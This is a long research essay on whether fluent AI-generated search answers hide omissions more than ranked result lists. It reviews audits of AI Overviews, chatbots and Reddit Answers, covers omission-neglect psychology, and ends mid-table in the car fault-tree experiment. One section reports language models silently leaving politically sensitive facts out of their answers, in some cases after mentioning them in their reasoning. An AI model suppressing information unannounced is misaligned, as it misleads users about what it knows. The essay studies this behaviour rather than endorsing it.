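# Whether fluent generated summaries hide omissions more effectively than ranked search results

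## How result lists and generated answers leave things out

Search engines answer a query in two main formats. A ranked list is a page of links in order of estimated relevance, each with a title and a short extract. It has been the standard form of web search since the 1990s. A generated answer is text that a language model writes in reply to the query, usually from web pages it has just retrieved and often with links to some of them as citations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Perplexity produce generated answers on request. Google puts one, called an AI Overview, above the ranked list on many result pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a 2025 Google figure that more than two billion people encounter these Overviews.

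Both formats leave things out, since ten links cannot show the whole web and a paragraph cannot hold the contents of ten pages. The worry about generated answers is that people reading one are less likely to notice a missing product, treatment or side of an argument than people looking at a list, and that they end up with worse beliefs as a result. Whether the worry is justified depends first on where each format loses items and whether the loss leaves a trace.

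### From the web to ten links

Google builds its result list in three stages, crawling, indexing and serving, and warns that not all pages make it through each one. In crawling, a program follows links from known pages to new ones and downloads what it finds, skipping pages that are behind a login or whose owners disallow crawling. In indexing, Google analyses the downloaded text and stores it in its index, a large database. It also groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to show. If a page that isn't picked contains a paragraph that the representative page lacks, most searchers will never see that paragraph, although it is still online.

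In the serving stage, Google matches the query against its index and ranks the matches by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. An indexed page may still not appear because the ranking system rates it as irrelevant or low-quality.

Search engines then split the results into pages. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counts nine or ten ordinary results on the first page of Google. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a click rate of about 0.63% for the second page, so almost nobody reaches the result at rank eleven, although it is only one click away.

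The last place a result list can leave something out is the extract, the line or two under a page's title. A page may discuss six options while its extract names only one. The searcher can at least expect this omission, since an extract is visibly part of a longer text.

### Retrieving, selecting and writing

Most generated answers come from retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Facebook, University College London and New York University introduced in 2020. Friedmann (2026) explains the process for lawyers in *Great Disappearance Acts*. The system turns the query into a vector, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of stored passages. It then passes the closest matches to a language model, which is instructed to rely on them when writing the reply. Asked about the causes of climate change, such a system might retrieve an article on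 greenhouse gases, a news story on deforestation and a government report on industrial emissions, then merge the three into one sentence. A cause that none of the three mentions is unlikely to appear in that sentence.

Google's AI Overviews use the same index and core ranking systems as the list of search results, according to Google's guide for website owners. Pages missing from the index are therefore missing from both formats. Unlike the list, an Overview can show a page only if its site is included in Google's generative features.

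In what Google calls query fan-out, the model writes several queries related to the user's question and retrieves results for those too. Google's example is a question about a weedy lawn, for which the model might also look up herbicides, ways to stop weeds from coming back, and how to "remove weeds without chemicals". Zhang and colleagues expect this to reduce the chance of omissions, since people using a list have to think of the extra searches themselves. That seems right for retrieval. A generated answer may well start from more material than the list does, but it loses some of that material after retrieval.

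The system does not use everything it retrieves. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages in each system's search log with the pages it cited, using about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages and left a median of five uncited. That gap is only a rough guide to omission, because an uncited page may repeat what a cited one contains, its content may have gone into the answer without credit, and the companies' logs may be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues also found that 15.6% of the answers involved no web search, so the model relied on what it had retained from training.

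Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, examined selection more directly. They put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on the forum site Reddit, and collected the full threads it retrieved. They then compared the comments it used with those it left out of the same thread. The omissions were not random, as the system favoured comments that were already prominent, and formal or directive language over accounts of personal experience. Someone scrolling through the thread would also have seen the prominent comments first, but could have kept reading to find the others.

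A model can omit things in the final stage, writing, even when it has the right material. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) tested this by giving models the source material for a survey article and checking what they wrote against a list of required items. The weaker models produced a "high-level but sparse narrative" that left out many of the items. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for summarising large collections of documents, includes a step to repair such omissions. It extracts individual insights from the documents, sorts them by theme, and summarises each theme. A second pass then compares each summary with the insights for its theme, flags any missing ones as "orphans", and has a model rewrite the summary to include them. Readers of an ordinary generated answer have no such list to check it against.

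Rewriting can also remove disagreement while keeping the facts. Reddit Answers uses far less first-person language than its source comments, so one person's experience becomes a general statement. Goyal and colleagues point out that a varied discussion can end up looking like a consensus.

If an item never enters the index, neither a result list nor a generated answer shows that it is missing. Omissions are easier to notice when an item ranks low or an extract cuts it off, because there is a link to the next page and the extract is plainly incomplete. When a model drops an item during selection or writing, the remaining sentences read continuously, with no visible gap.

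### Omission, demotion and error

An omission is a relevant entity, fact or viewpoint that was available to the system but is absent from what the user sees. An entity omission leaves out a named thing, such as a product, person, organisation or treatment. A viewpoint omission leaves out a position on a disputed question, or the reasons for it. An answer on road pricing that includes the words "some residents oppose the charge" but none of those residents' arguments still has a viewpoint omission.

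Demotion differs from omission because the item is still in the list, but so low that few people see it. Friedmann's article pairs generative search with shadow banning, the social-media version of demotion, in which a platform quietly reduces how many people see a post without deleting it. A determined user can still find a demoted search result by scrolling, but few people open the second page, so demotion differs less from omission in practice than in principle. Any fair comparison of the two formats therefore has to count buried results against the list.

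False statements are a separate problem, because an answer can leave out the best option even when every sentence in it is true and well sourced. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and found that 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages, while another 7.0% had no counterpart in the source text they could retrieve. They call this second failure "omission", meaning that the claim is in the answer but missing from the page. The omissions that matter for noticing gaps are the opposite kind, where the item is on the page but missing from the answer.

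Every summary has to leave things out, so an omission is not a fault in itself. The hard part is deciding which omissions matter. Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews average 83 words and seven references, which leaves about a dozen words per source.

The most developed test for omissions comes from TREC, the long-running evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) adopts a method that Ellen Voorhees set out in 2003. An assessor lists "nuggets", facts that a response either contains or does not, and marks as vital those that a good response must contain. The 2025 round, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), capped answers at 400 words. For each of its 105 questions, a language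 model drafted sub-questions and labelled them "vital" or "okay", and human annotators reviewed the result. One question was about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side. A good answer could leave out field hockey but not pay, which the question explicitly mentioned.

Under one test, an absence counts as an omission if the item was available and a good answer to the question needed it. This works well for facts and for many entities. It is less reliable for viewpoints, because which positions deserve a mention is often part of the dispute, and two careful assessors may disagree about it for the same reasons the disputants do. A cruder test is to compare the generated answer with the result list. If several first-page results include an option that the answer leaves out, that option is a possible omission. This comparison can't detect items missing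 from both.

### One option on three of ten pages

Suppose someone searches for a way to fix a lawn full of weeds and gets ten results, three of which mention sowing clover in place of grass. A generated answer to the same query covers herbicides, hand-weeding and mowing height but leaves out clover.

A person who reads only the generated answer has no chance of meeting the clover option. For a person with the list, the chance depends on how many pages they open. Call that number k, and suppose they choose at random. There are C(10,k) possible sets of k pages, and C(7,k) of those sets contain no mention of clover. The probability of meeting it at least once is therefore

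1 − C(7,k) / C(10,k).

The chance of finding clover is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for a reader who opens one page, 1 − 21/45 = 0.53 for two pages, and 1 − 35/120 = 0.71 for three. So the list guarantees little, since seven in ten people who open only one page miss clover, just as the reader of the generated answer does.

Most searchers start at the top of the list rather than choosing at random, so their chance of finding clover depends on where the three pages that mention it rank. One click is enough if one of those pages comes first, but someone who opens only the top three results will miss clover if the pages rank eighth, ninth and tenth. If ranking were unrelated to whether a page mentions clover, the chances averaged over many such searches would again be 0.30, 0.53 and 0.71 for one, two and three clicks. Those figures seem optimistic for an unusual option, since link-based ranking favours pages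 that many others link to.

Some people open none of the results and read only the titles and extracts. If none of the three extracts includes the word "clover", the list does no better for them than the generated answer. If one does, everybody who reads down the page sees the option without clicking, and the list does far better than the formula's estimate.

The pages may also copy one another. Copying changes how likely a list is to contain three pages that mention clover, but if exactly three of the ten do and the reader picks blindly, it doesn't change the reader's chance of finding one. Suppose each page has a 30% chance of mentioning clover. A reader who opens three independently written pages then has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, of seeing it mentioned. If all ten pages paraphrase one original, the probability stays at 0.30 however many the reader opens. Google's grouping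 of similar pages should catch near-identical copies, but it probably catches fewer loose paraphrases.

| Pages opened | Random choice, three mentions in ten | From the top, mentions at ranks 8–10 | All ten pages paraphrase one original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (extracts without "clover") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.30 |

The example assumes that the generated answer has dropped clover, which biases the comparison against generated answers. An answer that includes clover shows it to every reader. If generated answers include an option of this kind with probability p, a person who would otherwise open one random page is better off with the answer whenever p is above 0.30, and a person who would open three is better off only when p is above 0.71. Query fan-out could raise p substantially, since "remove weeds without chemicals" is the sort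 of search that turns up clover.

The two formats also distribute omissions differently across readers. Of a hundred people who each open one random page, about thirty learn of clover, and some of them will mention it to a neighbour. If a hundred people read the same generated answer, either all of them learn of it or none do. In practice they will not all read the same text. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews vary more than the result list when the same query is run twice, so another person's answer may contain what this one lacks, though that is little help to someone who searches once.

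### When the answer sits above the list

People now often see generated answers and ranked results together. When Google generates an AI Overview, the Overview appears above the ranked list by default. How often Google generates one depends heavily on the query. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues got an Overview for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. Xu and colleagues, using trending searches in March and April 2026, got one for only 13.7%, but for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions. The two studies disagree about politics, where viewpoint omission matters most. Xu and colleagues report markedly lower rates for politically sensitive topics, while Grossman and colleagues found Overviews on 93.8% of their political queries. The different kinds of query may explain much of the gap.

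Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes Overviews as a core feature that users cannot turn off, although they can apply a "Web" filter after each search to see only text links. The same help page advises readers to check important information in more than one place and to try other search results, which is sensible advice for someone who already doubts the answer.

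On a mixed page, an option can be missing from the Overview but still reachable through the links, as when the Overview leaves out clover and three of the links underneath lead to it. Someone who stops at the Overview is in the same position as the chatbot user, while someone who scrolls down and opens a link is back at 0.30. Google also hides the end of long Overviews behind a "Show more" button, so only people who press it see the items below the cut. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in Overviews were absent from the first page of results. The list is therefore a poor way to check the Overview's sources, but it may be a better way to find what the Overview lacks, since it is partly a different sample of the web.

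Google kept changing the layout through 2026, sometimes giving more room to generated answers and sometimes to outside pages. In late August, some Overviews began to open fully expanded on desktop computers, which pushes the list of results further down (Kerns, 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). In September, Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*) found ordinary-looking links at the bottom of Overviews that led to another generated answer in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In October, Google announced more links within the text of Overviews and AI Mode (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*). In November, it began adding a "Dive Deeper" section below AI Mode answers, with links to articles, images and descriptions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google gives publishers more visibility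 in AI Mode*). Experiments that used the 2024 or 2025 layouts therefore tested a page somewhat different from the current one.

### The claim in six premises

The claim that fluent generated answers hide omissions more effectively than ranked lists, and that this makes people's beliefs worse, depends on six premises.

1. Generated answers leave out relevant entities and viewpoints that a ranked list for the same query would have shown. If they rarely do, there is little to hide.
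2. People tend to overlook missing information and judge from what is in front of them. This would hold for any format, lists included.
3. Fluent writing adds to the problem by making an answer seem complete. This is the proposed mechanism, and it could be wrong even if generated answers do hide gaps better for some other reason.
4. People notice a gap or a slant less often in a generated answer than in a ranked list, because a list has cues that prose lacks: several sources side by side, visible fragments, a next page. The comparison between the formats stands or falls here. If people are equally blind to both, the list has no advantage in this respect.
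5. Few people look beyond the generated answer, so the links beside and beneath it seldom repair what it lacks.
6. Gaps that people fail to notice change which issues and options they consider important, and what they come to believe about them.

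## What generated answers omit compared with result lists

The first premise is that generated answers leave out things a result list would have shown. The obvious way to test it is to list every relevant option and argument on the first page of results, then check which ones the generated answer mentions. The large audits of 2025 and 2026 mostly count and compare cited pages instead, because a program can match millions of web addresses, while deciding whether two texts make the same argument takes judgement. These counts are reliable, but they support a weaker claim than the premise.

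### How many sources, and which ones

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 queries on each of eleven topics from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches from around 2018. They ran all 11,000 through Google and twice through OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, once with web search and once without. GPT-4o-mini with search cited a median of three sources, compared with nine or ten links in Google's result list and seven references in the average AI Overview. Google produced an AI Overview for only 57.8% of the queries.

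*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's result list with five generative systems, using 4,706 queries on subjects from politics to shopping. The table shows its counts alongside those from three other audits. All the systems date from 2024 and 2025.

| Audit | Date | Systems that write answers | Sources per answer | Links per result list |
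|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Published 2026 | GPT-4o-mini with search; AI Overviews | Median 3; mean 7 | 9–10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | July–August 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-5 Instant), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity Sonar, Grok 3, Copilot, Google AI Mode | Mean 4.3 across all six | Mean 10.3 (Google and Bing) |
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | AI Overviews; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Perplexity Sonar; GPT-4o Search; GPT-4o with optional search | Mean 9; 9; 14; 4; under 1 | 10 |
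| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | AI Overviews; Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean 9.2; 9.7 | Mean 8.8 |

By these figures, an AI Overview cites about as many pages as a result list shows, and the short source lists come mostly from chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

Averages also hide how much the number of sources in an overview varies with the question, whereas a results list has about ten links whatever the query. Overviews with two sources or fewer tend to answer short factual questions, such as the motto of a state university, where there is little to leave out. The few with more than 30 answer open questions, such as which jobs AI agents will replace.

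Google's list and the Overview return similar numbers of pages, but mostly different ones. Grossman and colleagues compared the list, the Overview and Gemini on the 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages both systems returned divided by the number of distinct pages returned by either. It was 0.18 for the list and the Overview, or roughly three shared pages when each returns about nine. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of an Overview's source domains were missing from Google's top ten results and 27% from the top hundred.

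Zhang and colleagues pooled the domains from 55,936 queries. Of these domains, 38% appeared in both kinds of search and 37% only in the generative systems. The remaining 25% matter more for omission, because a searcher could have reached these sites through Google or Bing, but none of the six generative systems cited them. The comparison favours the generative systems, because six systems will usually turn up more sites than two.

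Some of the mismatch arises because Overviews and result lists both change between identical searches. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same query twice from the same place and type of device, the two Overviews had a similarity of 0.66 and the two result lists 0.78. Both figures are far above the 0.18 similarity between an Overview and a result list, so Overviews and lists do draw on different pages.

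On a measure of overlap that gives more weight to top results, Google's list scored 0.23 against its own Overviews and 0.14 against Bing's list, although the Bing test used only 100 queries. Switching from Google to Bing appears to change a searcher's sources more than switching from Google's list to its Overview, yet few people would conclude that Google is hiding the sources that Bing shows.

### Different pages need not mean missing content

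An Overview on weedy lawns could cite two gardening sites that aren't on the first page of results and still recommend clover, as the first-page results do. Fewer links don't necessarily mean fewer viewpoints, because one encyclopedia article can set out four positions on a dispute, while ten news pages can repeat one agency report. An answer can also cite nine pages and take almost everything from one of them.

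Kirsten and colleagues came closest to measuring content directly. For Google's top 100 trending searches on 15 September 2025, they estimated the share of each topic's distinct concepts that each system covered. GPT-4o Search covered 72%, the result list 67% and Gemini 66%. The pattern was similar on two other days. GPT-4o with optional search covered only 51%, largely because it often answered news questions from memory. For example, when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it answered that he was alive.

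So at least one generated answer contained slightly more than the result list did, with fewer links. This is the strongest evidence against the general premise, but it comes from trending searches, where the facts are new and there may be little to argue about. A concept count also gives every concept equal weight, so a system can cover 72% of them and still omit the most important one.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached a less favourable result on a much larger scale. They ran about 11,400 queries through Google, in seven countries in autumn 2024 and in 243 countries between August and November 2025, and collected 2.8 million results. They turned each extract in a result list, and each sentence or bullet point in an Overview, into a vector. Their measure of variety is the average distance between the elements of a page:

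V = average of 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs of elements,

where a and b are the vectors of the two elements. V is close to zero when every sentence repeats the same point, and it rises as the sentences move apart in meaning. Overviews had lower variety than result lists in every category of query.

This gap could arise without any loss of information, because an Overview has a single style while a list has ten authors. To check, Aral and colleagues had one model paraphrase a quarter of the material and measured the gap again. It had grown, and it also remained when they used a different model to compute the vectors.

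Irrelevant results can raise a list's variety score, V. Suppose nine extracts about weeds lie 0.3 apart, and a tenth, from a shop that sells mower parts, lies 0.9 from each of them. Of the 45 pairs, 36 are 0.3 apart and nine are 0.9 apart, so V is 0.42. An Overview whose five sentences cover five different remedies, each 0.4 from the rest, scores lower, at 0.40, even though the list offers no more remedies. Some of the variety that Overviews lack is probably useful, but V can't separate it from the irrelevant part.

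### Publishers, forums and personal experience

Audits disagree about whose content generated answers may omit. Aral and colleagues worry about small websites because, in their data, Overviews link to the thousand most visited sites more often than the result list does. Two other audits found the opposite pattern. Kirsten and colleagues found that 38% of the list's domains were among the top thousand, compared with 34% for Overviews, and Grossman and colleagues also found that the list favours popular sites more.

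The studies use different popularity rankings and different countries, which may explain the conflict. Aral and colleagues also report that 23.3% of the domains in Overviews fell outside the top million, compared with 21.2% of those in result lists, which is hard to reconcile with their main finding. On current evidence, a site's size doesn't reliably predict whether an answer will omit it.

The pattern is much clearer for publishers that refuse AI crawlers. Google lets sites block Google-Extended, which keeps their pages out of Gemini's training and citations without affecting their place in ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, although both the list and the Overviews returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21, including the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times and Nature, block Google-Extended. Facebook, Yelp and Tripadvisor also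 block it, and Gemini never cited them either.

Gemini could not use these pages, so their absence isn't strictly an omission, but the user still misses links that the list would have offered. Overviews can access the blocked sites but cite them less often than the list does, even after allowing for popularity and subject. Facts usually remain available when one publisher is missing because other sites repeat them. Original work, such as the product tests run by Consumer Reports, one of the 21, is more likely to be lost.

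Generated answers also cite forums less often than result lists do. Reddit appeared in Google's list for 42% of the queries that Huang and colleagues ran, but among an Overview's sources for only 7%, partly because some queries produced no Overview. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of all results in the lists, 8.5% of the Overviews' sources and 0.1% of the sources cited by GPT-4o-mini with search. When Goyal and colleagues forced GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to search before answering questions taken from Reddit itself, seven of the 4,170 citations led to Reddit.

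Huang and colleagues also argue that Overviews make little use of the forum pages they cite. They split each Overview into single factual claims, about 15 on average, and had a language model estimate how many of those claims each cited page supports. Forum and social media pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for the pages cited with them. Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below that average, which could matter for searches about product reviews and side effects.

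These numbers measure how much of the answer a page supports, not how much of the page the answer left out. A forum thread could supply one crucial warning and still get a low score because it supports nothing else in the answer. The method also penalises short pages. When Huang and colleagues changed how they combined the scores within a page, the penalty for short pages in Overviews fell from 21.7 points to 1.1 on a test sample. Forum posts are often short, so some of their 22-point deficit may come from this penalty.

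The audit of Reddit Answers gives a closer view, because Goyal and colleagues had the full discussions. They built 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice communities, written between August 2025 and July 2026, and put each question to the system three times. This gave them 30,000 answers and 14.68 million comments from the underlying threads.

Every question came from a real post, so at least one relevant thread existed for each. Reddit Answers found the original post for only 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% from small ones. It may have found the same advice elsewhere, but most of what it retrieved matched the question less closely than the post it missed.

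Repeating a question often changed which posts were retrieved. Two runs of the same question retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for large communities and 24.6% for small ones. The two answers were usually almost identical when the posts matched and nearly always differed when they didn't. An audit that runs each query once therefore can't establish whether a gap in an answer would recur.

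Within threads, the system was much more likely to use popular comments. The median comment it used scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median unused comment. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those used. Comments that Reddit had flagged as controversial were also less likely to be used.

This is the best evidence of viewpoint omission in any of the audits, but it is indirect. Users downvote comments for being rude or wrong as well as for expressing unpopular views, and people who scroll through a thread also see the popular comments first.

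Generated answers lose even more of the personal experience. Goyal and colleagues found that comments written as personal experience had lower odds of selection, and that the comments' score and position explained only about a third of this difference. Rewriting then removed most of the personal voice that remained. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments but only 0.06% in the answers. They made up about 0.3% and 0.9% of GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's answers to the same questions, respectively.

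### Doubt and disagreement

A generated answer can keep every fact but leave out the uncertainty attached to it. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching, 1.5% when it searched, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The paper reports these drops of 40% and 60% from the no-search figure as a loss of hedging.

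However, the study used another generated answer as its baseline and didn't measure hedging in result lists, so its figures can't show that a list conveys more doubt. The paper also states that confident language stays intact, but its data hardly support this. Words of certainty such as "always" and "never" fell by half in Overviews, from 1.0% of the text to 0.5%, a slightly less steep drop than that of tentative words.

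Goyal and colleagues had a better baseline, since they compared answers with comments that people had written. Reddit Answers hedged 17% more than the comments it quoted. On the same questions, GPT-4o-mini hedged 21% less than those comments, and GPT-5 hedged about as much as they did. All three systems used fewer words of certainty than the comments. Whether a generated answer loses hedging therefore seems to depend on the system.

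The opening words of an answer also matter on disputed questions. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate-style queries, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. A third of the Overviews began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The opposing reasons may still appear later in the answer, so this is better evidence of slant than of omission.

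### Models that add perspectives nobody requested

*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the opposite fault, in which language models include perspectives that the user asked them to leave out. Its benchmark, PerspectiveBench, has 1,024 questions based on physics, biology and history textbooks. Each question has several correct explanations but asks for only one kind. For example, if a student asks only for the economic reasons for the fall of Rome, the ideal answer would cover the debasement of the currency and omit the Germanic invasions.

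The average question has about five valid lines of explanation, of which two fit the request and three do not. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks which of them an answer contains. This yields two scores:

- Recall is the share of the requested explanations that the answer includes.
- Precision is the share of the explanations in the answer that the user had requested.

Kim and Kim tested ten models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Gemma families. Given only the question, GPT-5 had a recall of 69% and a precision of 40%. An answer that included every valid explanation would have a precision of 41%, so GPT-5 was no more selective than an answer that left nothing out. Given only documents that supported the requested perspective, its recall was 79% and its precision 49%. An explicit instruction to exclude other perspectives raised precision to 52%. The same instruction slightly lowered precision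 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B.

Kim and Kim suspect that the cause is training, which tends to reward long, comprehensive answers. If they are right, this counts against the premise, because a model that can't keep the military explanation out of an economic answer should, when asked an open question, include sides the user had not thought of. A result list has no such tendency, since it returns whatever pages rank well for the words in the query.

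GPT-5 also missed about three in ten of the benchmark's requested explanations when answering from memory, and two in ten when given the right documents. Strict scoring accounts for part of this, because a three-step explanation counts as missing if the answer skips one step. For one-step explanations, GPT-5's recall was above 90%.

Kim and Kim attached a keyword search over the textbooks to three of the other models, which was the set-up most like real search. Recall ranged from 59% to 70% and precision from 31% to 39%, so the answers included unwanted material and also left out some of what the user wanted. A model that tends to add perspectives can therefore still leave gaps.

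The result may not carry over to search on disputed questions. Textbook explanations complement each other, as Rome can fall for both economic and military reasons, but the sides in a political dispute often deny each other's claims. A model that readily adds explanations may still tend to leave out opposing positions.

The other reason is length. GPT-5's answers from memory averaged 487 tokens, or word fragments, several times the length of a typical Overview. Kim and Kim found that models with supporting documents gave shorter answers that still included several perspectives, which weakens this objection. But even GPT-5's shorter answers were about twice as long as an Overview.

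### Refusals and silent gaps

Ranking, licensing and length can cause omissions without anyone intending to suppress a view. Political censorship may be deliberate. A model can refuse to answer or leave the sensitive part out of its answer, and the two look very different to a user.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured both refusals and omissions in 156,486 generated answers. In these answers, 14 models from 2024 described 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models came from American, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli developers and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V2.5 and YandexGPT. The prompt only asked the model to tell the user about the person.

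Refusals are easy to count, and they made up 3.3% of the answers. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when prompted in Russian. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

Omissions that an answer doesn't signal are harder to measure, because someone has to decide what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues based this on agreement among the models. If at least 80% of the models credited a person with an achievement or accused that person of a crime, they counted any model that didn't mention it as having omitted it. The models widely accused 310 figures from one group of developed countries of some crime, and GPT-4o left out at least one such accusation for 9% of those figures.

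Refusal and silent omission often did not occur together. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese political figures but often left out facts about them without saying so. That finding rests on very few cases, since the models' answers agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. The method counts an omission only when most models mention the fact, so it misses facts that most of them leave out. Models that wrote shorter answers also tended to score worse, and Noels and colleagues stress that they could not establish whether the omissions were intentional.

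DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, allows a more direct test because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) could therefore see what the model had available but left out of its answer, without a vote among other models. In February and March 2025, they asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had suppressed articles.

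Twelve topics (1.9%) produced a visible failure, four with error messages and eight with blank replies. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. In many of these cases the answer was completely off topic, so a user might well have realised that something was wrong. Neither problem occurred with any of 20 harmless topics.

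In a second comparison, Qiu and colleagues looked for gaps in answers that stayed on the subject. They passed R1's reasoning to a sister model, DeepSeek-V3, had it write an answer, and compared it with R1's answer. Of the 286 topics about specific events, there were 58 where V3's answer included the word for "fact" and R1's did not, and 52 where the same was true of "transparency". Some of these differences mean nothing, because two models will never choose identical words and the settings allowed a good deal of randomness. Still, an answer about a disaster can leave out official transparency and be entirely accurate and on topic.

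Users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere. Refusals are also the only kind of suppression that researchers can detect with a simple count, and by that count DeepSeek-R1 answered 98% of the sensitive questions.

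## Why people overlook missing information

When a source doesn't disclose an omission, people have no reason to look elsewhere unless they notice it themselves. The second premise is that they are bad at noticing omissions in any format. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, using faulty cars, product descriptions and court cases rather than search results. They call it omission neglect, the tendency to judge from the information given as if nothing important were missing.

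*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) distinguishes two ways people overlook missing information. They may never think about what is missing, or they may assume it would fit with what they already know, as when a shopper expects a beautiful product to work well.

### Four levels of noticing

Take the answer about weedy lawns that leaves out clover. "Noticing" the omission could mean any of four things:

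- A suspicious reader doubts that the answer is complete, but might doubt a complete answer just as much.
- A reader who recognises the gap can tell that this particular answer lacks a remedy.
- A reader who identifies the gap can name clover, or at least "planting something other than grass".
- A reader who corrects for the gap changes their judgment because of it, for example by not buying herbicide until they have looked further.

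People can reach one level without the others. A cautious gardener may hold off on the herbicide without knowing what the answer left out. Another may think of clover and still buy the herbicide because the answer made it sound like the obvious choice.

Whether people notice missing information can also depend on whether anyone asks them about it. Spontaneous noticing means realising that something is missing without being asked. Prompted noticing means reporting a gap in response to a question such as "Did this answer leave out any important options?" The question is a hint, so prompted rates should usually be higher than spontaneous ones. Prompted rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday searching, where nobody asks such questions.

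Many experiments measure noticing only indirectly. In one from the 2022 paper, 39 students read four good points about a pen and nothing about several other features, such as whether its ink smears. Students whom the experimenters had put in a good mood were 1.2 points less keen to buy it on a seven-point scale, which the experimenters interpreted as sensitivity to the missing information. A later experiment in the paper supports this interpretation, since the mood effect appeared only when the description was incomplete. But a low rating by itself shows at most that people corrected their judgment, not that they could say what was missing.

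### Separating detection from distrust

If many readers report a gap, they may be good at spotting gaps or they may distrust everything they read. To tell these apart, a researcher has to show some readers an incomplete answer and others a complete one, then ask both groups whether anything is missing. A "yes" about the incomplete answer is a hit, and a "yes" about the complete answer is a false alarm. The readers' sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

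d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives a z of 0, 60% gives 0.25, 40% gives −0.25 and 5% gives −1.64. When the hit and false-alarm rates are equal, d′ is zero, which means that readers can't tell incomplete answers from complete ones.

Suppose one group of readers has just seen a warning that AI answers are often incomplete. In this group, 60% of those who get the incomplete answer report a gap, but so do 50% of those who get the complete one, so d′ is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. In a group that saw no warning, 40% report a gap in the incomplete answer and only 5% in the complete one, so d′ is −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39. The warned readers report more gaps but are much worse at telling the incomplete answer from the complete one.

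If half of all answers were incomplete, 55% of the gaps that warned readers reported would be real (60 of 110), compared with 89% (40 of 45) for readers who weren't warned.

A study that shows everyone the same incomplete answer can measure how often readers notice the omission (the hit rate), but not how often they would suspect one in a complete answer. Asking readers to name the missing item helps a little, since someone who distrusts every answer is unlikely to guess it. The classic experiments on omission neglect mostly compared average ratings or estimates and did not calculate d′, a measure of how well people distinguish incomplete answers from complete ones, but several included a complete version for comparison.

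### The car that won't start

In the best-known experiment, from 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start (described in *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). The full tree had six main branches, ranging from a flat battery to vandalism, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two further groups saw trees missing three of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch of their tree.

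Someone who noticed the missing branches should have moved their share into "all other problems". The table shows the results when the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing. It also includes results for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Share of failures (%) | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, pruned tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree (16) |
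|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
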